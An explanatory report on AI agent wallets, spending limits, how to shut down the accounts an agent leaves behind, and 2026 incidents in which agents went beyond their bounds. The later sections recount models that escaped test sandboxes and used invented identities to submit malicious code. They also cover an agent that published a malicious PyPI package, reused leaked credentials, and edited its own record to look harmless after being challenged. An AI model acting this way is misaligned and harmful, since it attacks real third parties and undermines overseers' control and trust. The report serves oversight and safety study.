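Cloudflare announced Cloudflare Wallets in the summer of 2026. As Papper describes them, a person would put money into an Account Wallet and create Virtual Wallets for agents, each with an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. An agent that reached its limit could ask a human for an exception. The agent would use its Virtual Wallet through an API key, so a leftover copy of that key could be used to spend whatever the limits still allowed.

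Almost none of this worked when Cloudflare announced it. According to Cloudflare's documentation of 19 August, users could only reserve a *handle*, a name such as "studio.cloudflare.pay", which could not yet send, receive or hold funds. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, wrote on 30 September that cloudflare.pay lets agents spend from a linked wallet. The article refers to the August release, so this appears to describe the plan. Cloudflare's announcement and documentation don't state who will hold the keys, so the product's place in the custody table is still unknown.

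Even the handle is a lasting resource, because Cloudflare's customers can't change it, release it or move it to another account without asking support staff. An agent that reserved the wrong name could leave the studio stuck with it.

Cloudflare's product for sellers is further along than its wallets. The Monetization Gateway charges agents for access to websites and data through x402, with payments in USDC on Base. Grigera Naón reports that the gateway was in closed beta for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, and that Cloudflare planned to make it widely available by early 2027. Until Cloudflare Wallets can hold money, those buyers need a wallet from another company.

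Base already has working wallets for agents, and they differ mainly in whether a person approves each payment. Base MCP, which launched on 26 May according to MCP Directory (2026), connects an AI assistant to a person's existing wallet. The assistant prepares a payment and sends the user a link to review it, and the money moves only after the user approves. Base requires approval for every action that changes anything, including x402 payments. But the assistant can combine several actions into one approval, so a user should read the whole list before accepting.

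Coinbase's agentic wallet, which also runs on Base, lets the agent pay without asking, up to caps for each transaction and each session. The agent signs in with a one-time code that Coinbase's wallet skill sends by e-mail. This keeps the private key out of the agent's conversation, but whoever controls the mailbox after the task may be able to sign in and spend the remaining funds.

Two announcements in November added less than their headlines suggest. Basis Desk's *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (2026) reports a new connection between AI assistants and Coinbase Wallet that requires manual approval for transfers, much like Base MCP. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* reports on 11 November that Base had added wallets for agents, but Base's documentation had already listed several for months.

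### Many payments, each within the limit

A cap on each payment does little to limit total spending if the agent can keep paying. If the studio's wallet holds $100 and the owner caps each payment at $4, an agent stuck in a loop can buy the same $3 photograph 33 times, spending $99 without ever exceeding the cap.

An allowance for the whole task limits the loss. If it is $10, the wallet refuses the fourth purchase, which would bring the total to $12, and the loss stops at $9. The studio has still paid three times for one photograph. InfoQ points out that Cloudflare's three planned controls compare each payment with a fixed limit and can't express rules that relate one payment to another, such as "don't buy the same thing twice within an hour" or "ask before the first purchase from a new merchant". The operator has to write such rules into its own software.

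Agents also often do several things at once, and then even the allowance can fail. Suppose the agent sends five $3 payments at the same moment. If the wallet checks each one before recording any of the others, it finds five times that nothing has been spent, and approves them all:

5 × $3 = $15

That is $5 over the allowance. InfoQ notes that Cloudflare hadn't published how its allowance would handle this case. A smart contract avoids the problem because the blockchain puts withdrawals in order and the contract updates its total after each one. It would allow three of the five and refuse the other two.

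A cruder safeguard, which works with any wallet, is to keep the balance small. If the studio puts in only $10, the ledger will not transfer more than $10, even if the software miscounts. Papper similarly favours small balances, since an owner has less to worry about with $10 than with $1,000. For a short task, the balance is a better limit than any setting.

### Agents meant to support themselves

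Some developers have given agents wallets so that they can keep running without an operator. Implexa, a directory of tools for agents, lists a wallet tool with two versions. For a "managed" wallet, a person sets the limits and registers a passkey, which works through face recognition or a security key. An "unmanaged" wallet has "no human owner". Both start with limits of $50 a day and $25 per transaction, but with an unmanaged wallet, no person has an owner's key to cancel the agent's access. At $50 a day, the agent could spend $1,500 in a month if somebody kept refilling the wallet.

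In February 2026, Conway Research, a company founded by the developer Sigil Wen, released Automaton, an open-source program for agents that pay their own running costs. When it first runs, Automaton creates a private key and saves it in a file on the machine. It uses USDC to pay for computing time and a language model, and has to earn more by selling goods or services. It switches to cheaper models as its balance falls, and stops when it can no longer pay. It can also start copies of itself and give them money.

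The survival time of such an agent is easy to estimate. If it has a balance *B*, costs *c* a day and earns *e* a day, with *c* greater than *e*, it can run for:

*B* / (*c* − *e*) days

An agent that starts with $20, spends $2 a day and earns 50 cents a day can run for about 13 days, compared with ten if it earns nothing. A $20 gift adds as much to its wallet as 40 days of sales, so a wallet that stays full isn't proof that the agent supports itself. To show that it does, someone would have to separate customers' payments from gifts by its creator or enthusiasts, and check that the payments alone cover its costs.

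Automaton depends heavily on people, although Conway promoted it as an AI that needs no human. A person installs the program, writes its first instructions and normally supplies its first money. The wallet's key is in an ordinary file, so anyone who administers the machine can copy the key and empty the wallet, or stop the program. The agent also depends on companies that sell it computing time and access to a model, and any of them can refuse to serve it. Stopping the agent would be harder if it had already moved money to copies on other machines, because someone would have to find each copy too.

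Truth Terminal, the best-known AI with a public wallet, had much less control over its money than its fame suggests. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024 as a language model that posts on Twitter. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin. In October, an anonymous person launched a digital token called GOAT, based on a joke religion from the model's posts. Truth Terminal promoted the token, and people sent some to its wallet. The price then rose until the wallet was worth more than a million dollars on paper, and news reports called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

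Ayrey, not the model, controlled the wallet. He could also review the model's posts before they appeared, so he could have stopped both the spending and the promotion. The million dollars was a value based on the market price, not cash, and selling a large holding of such a token would have pushed the price down. People who owned GOAT had a reason to spread the story of a rich AI because it attracted buyers.

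The money in the agent's wallet was real, and most of it came from strangers. Anyone who knows a blockchain address can send funds to it. If an operator publishes an agent's address, the wallet may receive new funds after the operator empties it, and an agent that has kept a copy of the key can spend them.

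## Closing down what is left when the task ends

Closing down a project involves more than emptying a wallet, and the order of the steps matters because the remaining resources depend on one another. A host may need to charge a final bill to the card after the customer cancels, or may e-mail a code before it deletes a domain. An operator who closes the card or e-mail account too early can be left unable to close the rest.

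The pottery studio's agent left behind a hosting account, an API key, a domain name, a monthly subscription and about four dollars in digital money. Suppose the owner had signed in to Stripe with an e-mail address created for the agent. Cloudflare then opened the hosting account under that address, and the domain's contact details also list that address. Two months later, the owner wants to move the website and its domain to the studio's own Cloudflare account and get rid of everything else.

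### Finding everything

Stripe's status command lists the project's providers, services and plans, and another command shows six months of spending by provider. Neither would show the wallet, which the agent created on the studio's computer. Domains are easy to miss as well. Cloudflare's *FAQ* explains that they don't appear among a customer's active subscriptions, because a registration isn't a subscription. The owner should also search the agent's mailbox for welcome messages and receipts, and compare them with the card statement.

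A company can practise tracing an agent's activity before it needs to. Lowenstein Sandler suggests picking one important agent workflow and trying to work out, from records alone, which credentials the agent used and which outside systems it contacted. The firm also asks which of those records would still exist 90 days later.

### The closing order

1. Stop new spending. The owner stops the agent and any schedule that would restart it, turns off automatic refills of the wallet, and lowers Stripe's spending limits, leaving enough for the final bills. The card stays on file for now. If the agent kept running, it could buy new services while the owner was closing the old ones.

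2. Decide what to keep and name its owner. The studio keeps the domain and the pages, and the owner records who is responsible for them and when to review them. This has to come before any deletion. Stripe warns that its command for removing a service deletes it at the provider and that nobody can undo this, so the owner also makes a backup.

3. Transfer what the studio is keeping. The owner changes the domain's contact address to the studio's usual one and approves the change from both mailboxes. They then ask Cloudflare to move the registration to the studio's own account, which has five days to accept. The contact change comes first because Cloudflare refuses a move while one is pending, and otherwise moves the old contact details unchanged. The move carries over no other settings, so the owner notes them down and publishes the pages again from the new account.

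4. Cancel credentials at their issuers. The owner revokes the API key in Cloudflare's settings. Doing this before the final bill prevents anyone with a copy from adding to it.

5. Settle and cancel subscriptions. The owner cancels the paid plan, pays what is due and downloads the invoices. At Cloudflare, the plan continues until the end of the billing period, with no refund for unused time. Some features need turning off separately first.

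6. Move the remaining funds. The owner sends the four dollars, less any network fee, to a wallet they control, and keeps the old key until the ledger shows the transfer. This comes before closing accounts because some wallets need an account or an e-mailed code to sign in.

7. Close the accounts. The owner disconnects Cloudflare from Stripe, removes the card from the old hosting account and deletes that account. The Stripe account made for the agent can go next.

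8. Close the agent's mailbox. Until every other account is closed or moved, the owner may need the mailbox for password resets, approval links and final bills.

If a credential leaks, the owner should depart from this order and revoke it immediately, even if that breaks the website for an afternoon.

In other cases, checking first whether the live site uses the key can prevent an outage. The studio's pages don't use it, but a shop that reads its prices from a database would stop working without its key. Stripe's tool can replace a key and update its own stored copy, but someone has to copy the new key to the live site by hand. Removing a person from an account may not end access. Cloudflare's *Account API tokens* describes tokens that keep working after the person who created them leaves the organisation, which is useful for permanent software but risky for a forgotten agent.

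Closing everything down might take only an hour of work, but waiting periods can delay the finish. Cloudflare won't move a domain between accounts until the domain is more than ten days old. According to Cloudflare's *Resolve "cannot remove payment method"*, services that bill by usage can still produce charges for 30 days after cancellation, and the card has to stay on file until the customer has paid those charges.

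### What deletion removes

Deleting a Cloudflare user also deletes every account of which that user is the primary owner or the last active member, and removes any other people from those accounts. This is safe for the studio because the agent's address has only one account. If the agent had worked under the owner's usual address, deleting the user to get rid of one website could delete the studio's other websites too. The customer also loses access to old invoices, and Cloudflare can't send them again.

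Cloudflare's instructions for deleting an account cover domains, subscriptions and billing information but don't mention API tokens. ZenRows, which sells a tool for collecting data from websites, promises to disable a customer's API keys as soon as the customer deletes the account. If a provider makes no such promise, the operator should revoke the keys separately.

Cancelling a subscription can also delete data. Strapi, which hosts software for managing website content, has customers cancel by deleting the project, which permanently removes everything in it. Supabase, a database company, lets customers switch to a free plan immediately and keep credit for the unused time, but may still charge them for excess usage. Zuplo's *Deleting your Account* sets out an order much like the studio's. Customers remove their domains, projects and team members, then cancel the paid plan and wait for the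 billing cycle to end.

Deleting a domain that is more than five days old starts a waiting period, after which anyone can register the name. The new owner could then receive e-mail sent to old addresses at that domain, including password resets. Before giving up a domain, the operator should switch every account that uses one of its addresses to a different address.

### Two wrong orders

#### Closing the mailbox first

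Suppose the owner closes the agent's mailbox first, because it looks the least useful, and then tries to change the domain's contact email to the studio's address. Cloudflare needs approval from the old address, which nobody can now give, so the request lapses after seven days. If the owner has also forgotten the hosting password, the reset message goes to the closed mailbox. Meanwhile, the monthly charges continue.

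Deleting the domain wouldn't solve the problem, because it requires a code that Cloudflare e-mails to the account's top-level administrators and that expires after 30 minutes. In this example, the only administrator's address is the one the owner has just closed. The owner would have to reopen the mailbox, if its provider allowed that, or persuade Cloudflare's support staff that the account was theirs.

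#### Removing the card first

Suppose instead that the owner tries to remove the card while the subscription is active. Cloudflare doesn't allow this, so the owner asks the bank to cancel the card. The subscription stays open, and the next payment fails.

By trying to stop a small monthly charge, the studio could lose its domain name months later, which would be the greater loss. If the domain is still in the old account, Cloudflare tries to renew it about 30 days before it expires, fails, and tries three more times. The website keeps working for 30 days after the expiry date, then shows a suspension page for ten days. For the next 30 days, the owner may be able to recover the name by paying a restoration fee as well as the renewal. After a final five days, Cloudflare releases the name for anyone to register.

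OpenAI's *Removing a payment method* states that removing a card doesn't cancel a subscription, but Strapi cancels a subscription immediately if the customer removes the card attached to it.

### Testing the result

To test whether revoking an API key worked, the owner first uses the key for a harmless request, such as reading a setting, and confirms that it succeeds. After revocation, the same request should fail. Without the earlier success, a failure might only mean that the key never had permission for that request.

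One failed request may not show that a deleted key has stopped working for good. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon reports ten trials by the security company Aikido in which deleted Google keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, because the deletion reached some of Google's servers later than others. Two other types of Google credential stopped working faster, in about a minute and about five seconds. Google may have changed the delay since, but repeating the test after 30 minutes is an easy precaution with any provider. The owner should keep one copy of the key for the test and delete that copy afterwards.

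The billing test takes longer. If the owner cancels on 10 March and the billing period ends on 31 March, an April invoice may still include usage from March. Charges for April should be zero, but the owner may not see that until May. Yearly charges won't show up in this test, so the owner should also check the automatic renewal setting of any domain they don't intend to keep.

Finally, the person named as owner should sign in from their own computer, without the agent's files or saved passwords. Requesting a password reset is a good way to find out whether messages reach the right mailbox. The completed project looks like this:

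| Resource | What happened to it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Website and domain | Moved to the studio's own account | The owner can sign in, change a page and see the domain |
| API key | Revoked | The request that used to work fails, and fails again after 30 minutes |
| Subscription | Cancelled, with the last bill paid | The next full billing period brings no charge |
| Digital money | Sent to the owner's wallet | The ledger shows the transfer and an empty old wallet |
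| Old hosting and Stripe accounts | Deleted | Sign-in fails, and the studio's website still works |
| Agent's mailbox | Closed last | No remaining account uses its address |

### Who should do the closing

The agent is well placed to do the cleanup because it knows what it opened, but it may crash first or lack the necessary access. Cloudflare's *Delete Subscription* requires a token with permission to change billing, which an agent that only publishes pages shouldn't have. Cloudflare restricts account deletion through its API to "tenant admins", so the studio's owner would have to use the website. Revoking the agent's credentials in step 4 also prevents it from carrying out the later steps.

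#### Do agents clean up after themselves?

No published test appears to measure whether agents close accounts, cancel keys or return money when a task ends. The nearest evidence comes from server maintenance. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a repair worked, but only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up.

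All the cleanup checks came from two tasks. In one, the agents had to restore a data service and close the record of the incident, and only 1 of 54 cleanup checks passed. Many strong attempts restored the service but left the incident marked as open. In the other task, which involved leftover installation files and incorrect settings, 188 of 432 checks passed. The agents couldn't see the checks, so some may have been able to clean up but not realised that they should. Two tasks are too few for the overall pass rate of 38.9% to serve as an estimate for leftover accounts. But an agent can finish the visible job well and still leave things behind, as happened with all 18 combinations.

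Agents can make mistakes in cleanup even when explicitly told to do it. *RepoClean* (2026) asked coding agents to remove obsolete code from software projects. In one case, an agent kept a method it should have deleted. In another, an agent deleted an interface the program still needed, then wrote a test to check that the interface was gone. That test passed, but one of the program's existing tests failed.

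A second agent assigned to clean up may also miss things. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real deployment in which an oversight agent cleaned up after another agent had installed software without permission. The oversight agent removed the main package but missed 107 folders and a damaged index file, which a full review found three days after the incident.

To get better evidence, researchers would need to inspect what remains after an agent stops. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed existing evaluations and found that some don't state what happens to running processes or report checking that everything had returned to its original state.

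#### When cleanup deletes too much

An agent that deletes too much during cleanup can do more damage than one that leaves a key behind. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), whose title means "I broke something", relays a developer's account of a cleanup by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent was clearing a test copy of a project that contained 614 folders linked to the developer's real files. It followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The developer's account is the only evidence, but the mistake is plausible, and online accounts contain similar links. For example, a database that looks like part of a test may also supply the live website.

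Stripe's tool normally asks for confirmation before it removes a service, but the option that automatically answers confirmation prompts also applies to removals. An operator who lets an agent do the cleanup should leave that option off.

#### Dividing the work

An operator who closes everything by hand is less likely to delete a live database by accident, but may not know the database exists. The agent should therefore list each account, key and payment permission when it acquires it, and store the list where it will survive a crash. At the end of the task, the agent can propose what to close. The operator then decides what to keep, approves any permanent deletion and completes the steps that require a person to sign in.

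Automatic deletion by the service is a useful backup when both of them forget, but the service can't tell what somebody still needs. Someone away from their desk for an hour could lose a temporary Cloudflare account they meant to claim. The slower process for expired domains gives owners time to notice, because the website stops working weeks before they lose the name. Outsiders may also help, as GitHub did when it removed material that agents had left during AISI's tests, but an operator can't count on it.

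Someone other than the agent should run the final tests. In *RepoClean*, an agent deleted the wrong interface and still passed the test it had written for itself.

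## What agents have acquired without being asked

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and testers disclosed that agents had, without being asked, opened or taken over accounts on services unrelated to their tasks. The pottery studio's agent, by contrast, opened accounts because its owner wanted a website, and the owner could trace them afterwards. The best-documented cases of unrequested accounts come from cybersecurity tests, in which researchers have a model attack a simulated network to see how dangerous it could be. The testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users get, so these cases are better evidence of what agents can acquire than of how often this happens in everyday work.

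### The AISI tests of July 2026

AISI set its agents a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. To compare a new version of the network with an older one, AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet in ways AISI had not approved. AISI counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July.

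| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its bounds in about 21% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 3%, which was a single run. Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 were part of one long effort by one agent, so they aren't 17 independent cases.

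The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Nobody reviewed the agents' actions before they took effect. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the instructions listed which networks the agents could attack, but did not explain how they could use the public internet and did not forbid them to deceive people.

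Some instructions also contained a mistake that put the intended way into the network off limits, which left the agent with no legitimate solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it received these instructions. (These are not the same ten runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet.)

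Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions, and Chaos Labs blames the design of the test more than the models. AISI accepts that its choices contributed, but reports that in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The faulty instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

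### What the agents left on GitHub

Most of the accounts were on GitHub, where programmers publish code and work on it together. In the most serious run, which lasted about 34 hours, Mythos 5 mistook a real developer's project for part of the exercise and tried to get malicious code accepted into it. It opened e-mail and GitHub accounts under invented names. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted the code from one GitHub account and used another to pose as a satisfied user who had checked it. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas recognised the code as malicious and warned the developer, who rejected the submission.

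In a different run, the agent left far more behind. By Chaos Labs' count, it created 145 repositories (project folders), 33 software releases, four public notes and four organisations (shared accounts for teams). One note exposed an access token for the agent's GitHub account.

Agents in other runs found that token and began using the account. AISI had separated the runs on its own machines, but they could all reach GitHub, which accepted the token from any of them. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) reports that some of these agents thought they had come across a competitor in the same challenge, while others recognised another copy of themselves. One wrote ground rules asking everyone using the account not to use up the shared API allowance, to wait before overwriting a shared task file, and to save any solution where "future" agents could find it.

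It is hard to tell how deliberate the original handover was. AISI reports that one agent publicly offered to collaborate and left instructions for reusing its accounts. Pignati writes that an agent first made the token public as part of setting up its own attack. Both can be true if the agent exposed the token for its own use and the invitation came later. AISI was also running many of these agents at once, so some may have been using the account while the agent that created it was still working.

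GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the agents that picked up the token. It used the inherited account and then, according to Noqta, registered accounts with six outside networking services, but the setup it was trying to build never worked. These two actions were the only unsanctioned ones by an OpenAI model. They show that a token obtained and exposed by one company's model can give another company's model access, even in a run that was supposed to be separate.

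#### How long the accounts lasted

GitHub suspended one account during the tests, after the agent had created several malicious repositories. SC Media reports that the agent then appealed to get the account back. Appealing a suspension is a more active step than leaving an account open after a task.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. This stopped the agents, but what they had left on GitHub was still there. AISI had to notify GitHub, and the two worked together to remove it and to warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its report on 4 August.

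AISI's summary doesn't date each removal, but the other dates set approximate limits. If the removals were complete by publication, an account opened on 25 July lasted ten days at most, and anything still online when the runs ended stayed online for up to another week. AISI needed about an hour to stop the agents and possibly several days to deal with their accounts, even with GitHub's help.

Any leaked credential has to be revoked, so deleting the note that exposed the token would not have been enough. GitHub could not close the e-mail addresses or the accounts at the six networking services. Only the companies that provided them, or someone with the logins, could do that. AISI says it contacted the other affected parties.

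AISI searched the records of all 122 runs, containing 212,840 messages, with software and then by hand to find out what had happened. The agent's own public record would have been unreliable, because when people challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Lowenstein Sandler concludes that organisations should consider whether an agent needs permission to change records that investigators may later rely on. A list of accounts that an agent keeps for its operator is useful for cleanup after an ordinary task, but an operator who suspects misconduct has to compare it with records that the agent can't edit.

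AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them.

#### What the October reviews added

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, eight of which had received less attention than the attack on the developer's project. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of Anthropic's findings, the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of those eight runs. Elsewhere it put files on a sharing service, published a fake payment page and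 tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Neither organisation confirmed that any of this gave the model access to someone else's system.

The password attempts seem to conflict with AISI's statement in August that no agent had attacked its systems, though both accounts may be true if AISI did not count the machine it had assigned to the agent. Either way, the model looked for credentials in more runs than a reader would expect from the original summary.

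Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less prominent.

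In the original tests, the model sometimes reached the right conclusion. Pignati quotes reasoning in which the model judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". The model then carried on. One possible reason such doubts didn't last is that an agent on a long job periodically replaces its working notes with a shorter summary. Pignati reports that the summary could turn a suspicion that someone was real into a flat statement that the person was part of the simulation. The agent then relies on the summary as its memory, so it may treat a real person's account as part of the test for the rest of the run.

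### A mailbox and a package account

Anthropic had already disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into outside systems during three cybersecurity tests, and it later identified a fourth case. Anthropic (2026) was most concerned about the incident involving Mythos 5. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As in AISI's tests, the cyber safeguards were off.

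The model decided that it could solve the challenge by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. To publish there, it needed a PyPI account, which required an e-mail address. Many e-mail providers required a phone number, and a phone number cost money. The model therefore looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services, but it failed to get any money.

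The model then found a free e-mail provider, registered with PyPI and published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in isolation to check whether they are dangerous. One company's scanner leaked its credentials while checking the package, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

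In Anthropic's timeline, the periods when the model was trying to get accounts make up about a quarter of the run. Of 1,881 numbered actions, about 215 fall in the period when it was trying e-mail providers and another 260 in the period when it was looking for a phone number. During the second period it briefly looked for money to make one purchase, but it went back to the package once it had a free mailbox.

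| What the model sought | Why it needed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money | To pay for a phone number | Failed |
| Phone number | To register an e-mail address | Failed |
| E-mail account | To register with PyPI | Obtained free |
| PyPI account | To publish the package | Obtained |
| A security company's credentials | To look for the flag | Obtained through the scanner, and used |

PyPI removed the package within an hour. That ended the immediate danger to people installing software, but it didn't by itself close the PyPI account or the mailbox, or cancel the stolen credentials. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. The model was preparing another malicious package when the run reached its time limit and ended.

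### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, so it appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. If so, the main remedy was to make sure test environments were really closed off.

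Anthropic had begun to change its view by 31 August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still gave weight to the misleading instructions, but added two faults in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic called these *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

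In one of the experiments that led to the revision, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but during the incident it had clearly recognised such signs only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that a server was on the public internet made it abandon the original route every time, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package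 in 22% of those replays.

Another experiment bears on instructions such as "don't open any new accounts". The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. This was a hacking exercise in which the model was already committed to a plan, so the figures may not apply to ordinary work. But an operator who writes the rule once, at the start of a long task, shouldn't assume it will still have much effect hours later.

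These results count strongly against the simple form of the July explanation, but they don't establish that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, although its answers sometimes contradicted each other. It admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers described their question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for inspecting the model's internal state gave only weak hints that it was less confident than it sounded.

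Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight in any of its four incidents. The table of what Mythos 5 sought fits the first finding, since each item was a means to the next. But the other two findings can't be extended to AISI's tests, where agents shared an account and one altered its public record after being caught. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic nevertheless rated the two Mythos 5 cases as about equally serious. In AISI's test the model had at least begun with permitted methods.

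To check for missed incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not the rate for agents with a hard task and an open internet connection, because the search covered transcripts of every kind, and in most of them the model would have had little opportunity to open an account.

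### Accounts that belonged to someone else

Anthropic had started looking for incidents because OpenAI disclosed one of its own. During an evaluation, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. TechSpot reports that the models also compromised accounts at four other online services.

Accounts that an agent has taken over need different treatment from the ones Mythos 5 created on GitHub. GitHub could delete those without hurting anyone because they belonged to invented people, but a taken-over account has a legitimate owner who still needs it. The owner has to keep it open, replace its credentials and check whether the agent added any of its own. The operator may have no right to do more than tell the owner what happened. In Anthropic's tests, an internal research model also got into accounts belonging to outsiders.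 It stopped when it realised they were real, but in most of the replays it carried on, so Anthropic thinks the outcome may have been lucky.

### Controlled tests of getting accounts, money and computing power

Well before these incidents, researchers were testing whether agents could acquire resources. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment and colleagues at the organisation now called METR gave simple agents 12 tasks relevant to surviving and spreading without human help, such as setting up a language model on a new server. The agents used the best models of the time but completed only the easiest tasks.

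*RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at AISI, divided self-replication into 20 families of tasks, including obtaining money and computing power. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 families. Models could start rented servers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and similar services require and to build a setup that would keep running. By the end of 2025, two newer models had success rates above 60% on AISI's self-replication tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but AISI judged that an attempt would probably fail in real conditions.

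Newer models have since overtaken all the ones tested, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The incidents of 2026 provide a partial update. Mythos 5 got mailboxes, GitHub accounts and a PyPI account without anyone's help. In the PyPI case, it got stuck where it needed money and a phone number, and Pignati credits GitHub's sign-up checks with blocking several of the agents' attempts to create more identities. The obstacles that RepliBench identified were evidently still stopping agents in some cases a year later. They matter less in schemes such as Stripe's, where the user has usually dealt with them before the agent starts.

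METR and *RepliBench* tested whether agents could acquire things when told to. The newest experiments give an agent another goal and measure whether it will overstep its limits to reach it. In one, built by Anthropic, the challenge could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%.

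Anthropic thinks better training may account for some of the improvement, but according to XenoSpectrum, AISI can't rule out that the newer models were more careful because they recognised a test. Anthropic also cautions that in its simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better or worse on the real internet.

Anthropic also tested whether flawed training could be a cause. It trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating could earn a reward, then put it into simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other simulated systems to complete its task. None of the company's ordinary models went as far in the same simulations. This makes flawed training a plausible contributor, but Anthropic doesn't regard it as the only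 cause, and it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the PyPI case.

None of these experiments measures what an agent has acquired by the end of an ordinary, solvable job. A researcher could run one that does fairly cheaply, for example by giving an agent a small website to build, a wallet with a few dollars in it and a dozen imitation services that accept sign-ups, only some of them useful for the job. Comparing the accounts, keys and money the agent has at the end with what the job required would give a rate of surplus acquisition, which can't be calculated from the incidents.

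## Judging whether lasting resources are a sign of power-seeking

Long before agents opened accounts on GitHub and PyPI, researchers were debating whether an AI system with a harmless goal would gather resources nobody had asked it to gather. They mostly had far more capable systems in mind, but their arguments are still relevant to leftover accounts because they give reasons why an agent might or might not acquire one.

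### Why many goals favour acquiring resources

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk, uses the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also gather space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that even a goal as innocent as chess gives the robot a reason to rob a bank, because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors.

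The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the idea, the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, in 2012. He argued that some goals are useful as means to a wide range of other goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the means Bostrom had in mind: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

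Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a longer argument on this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
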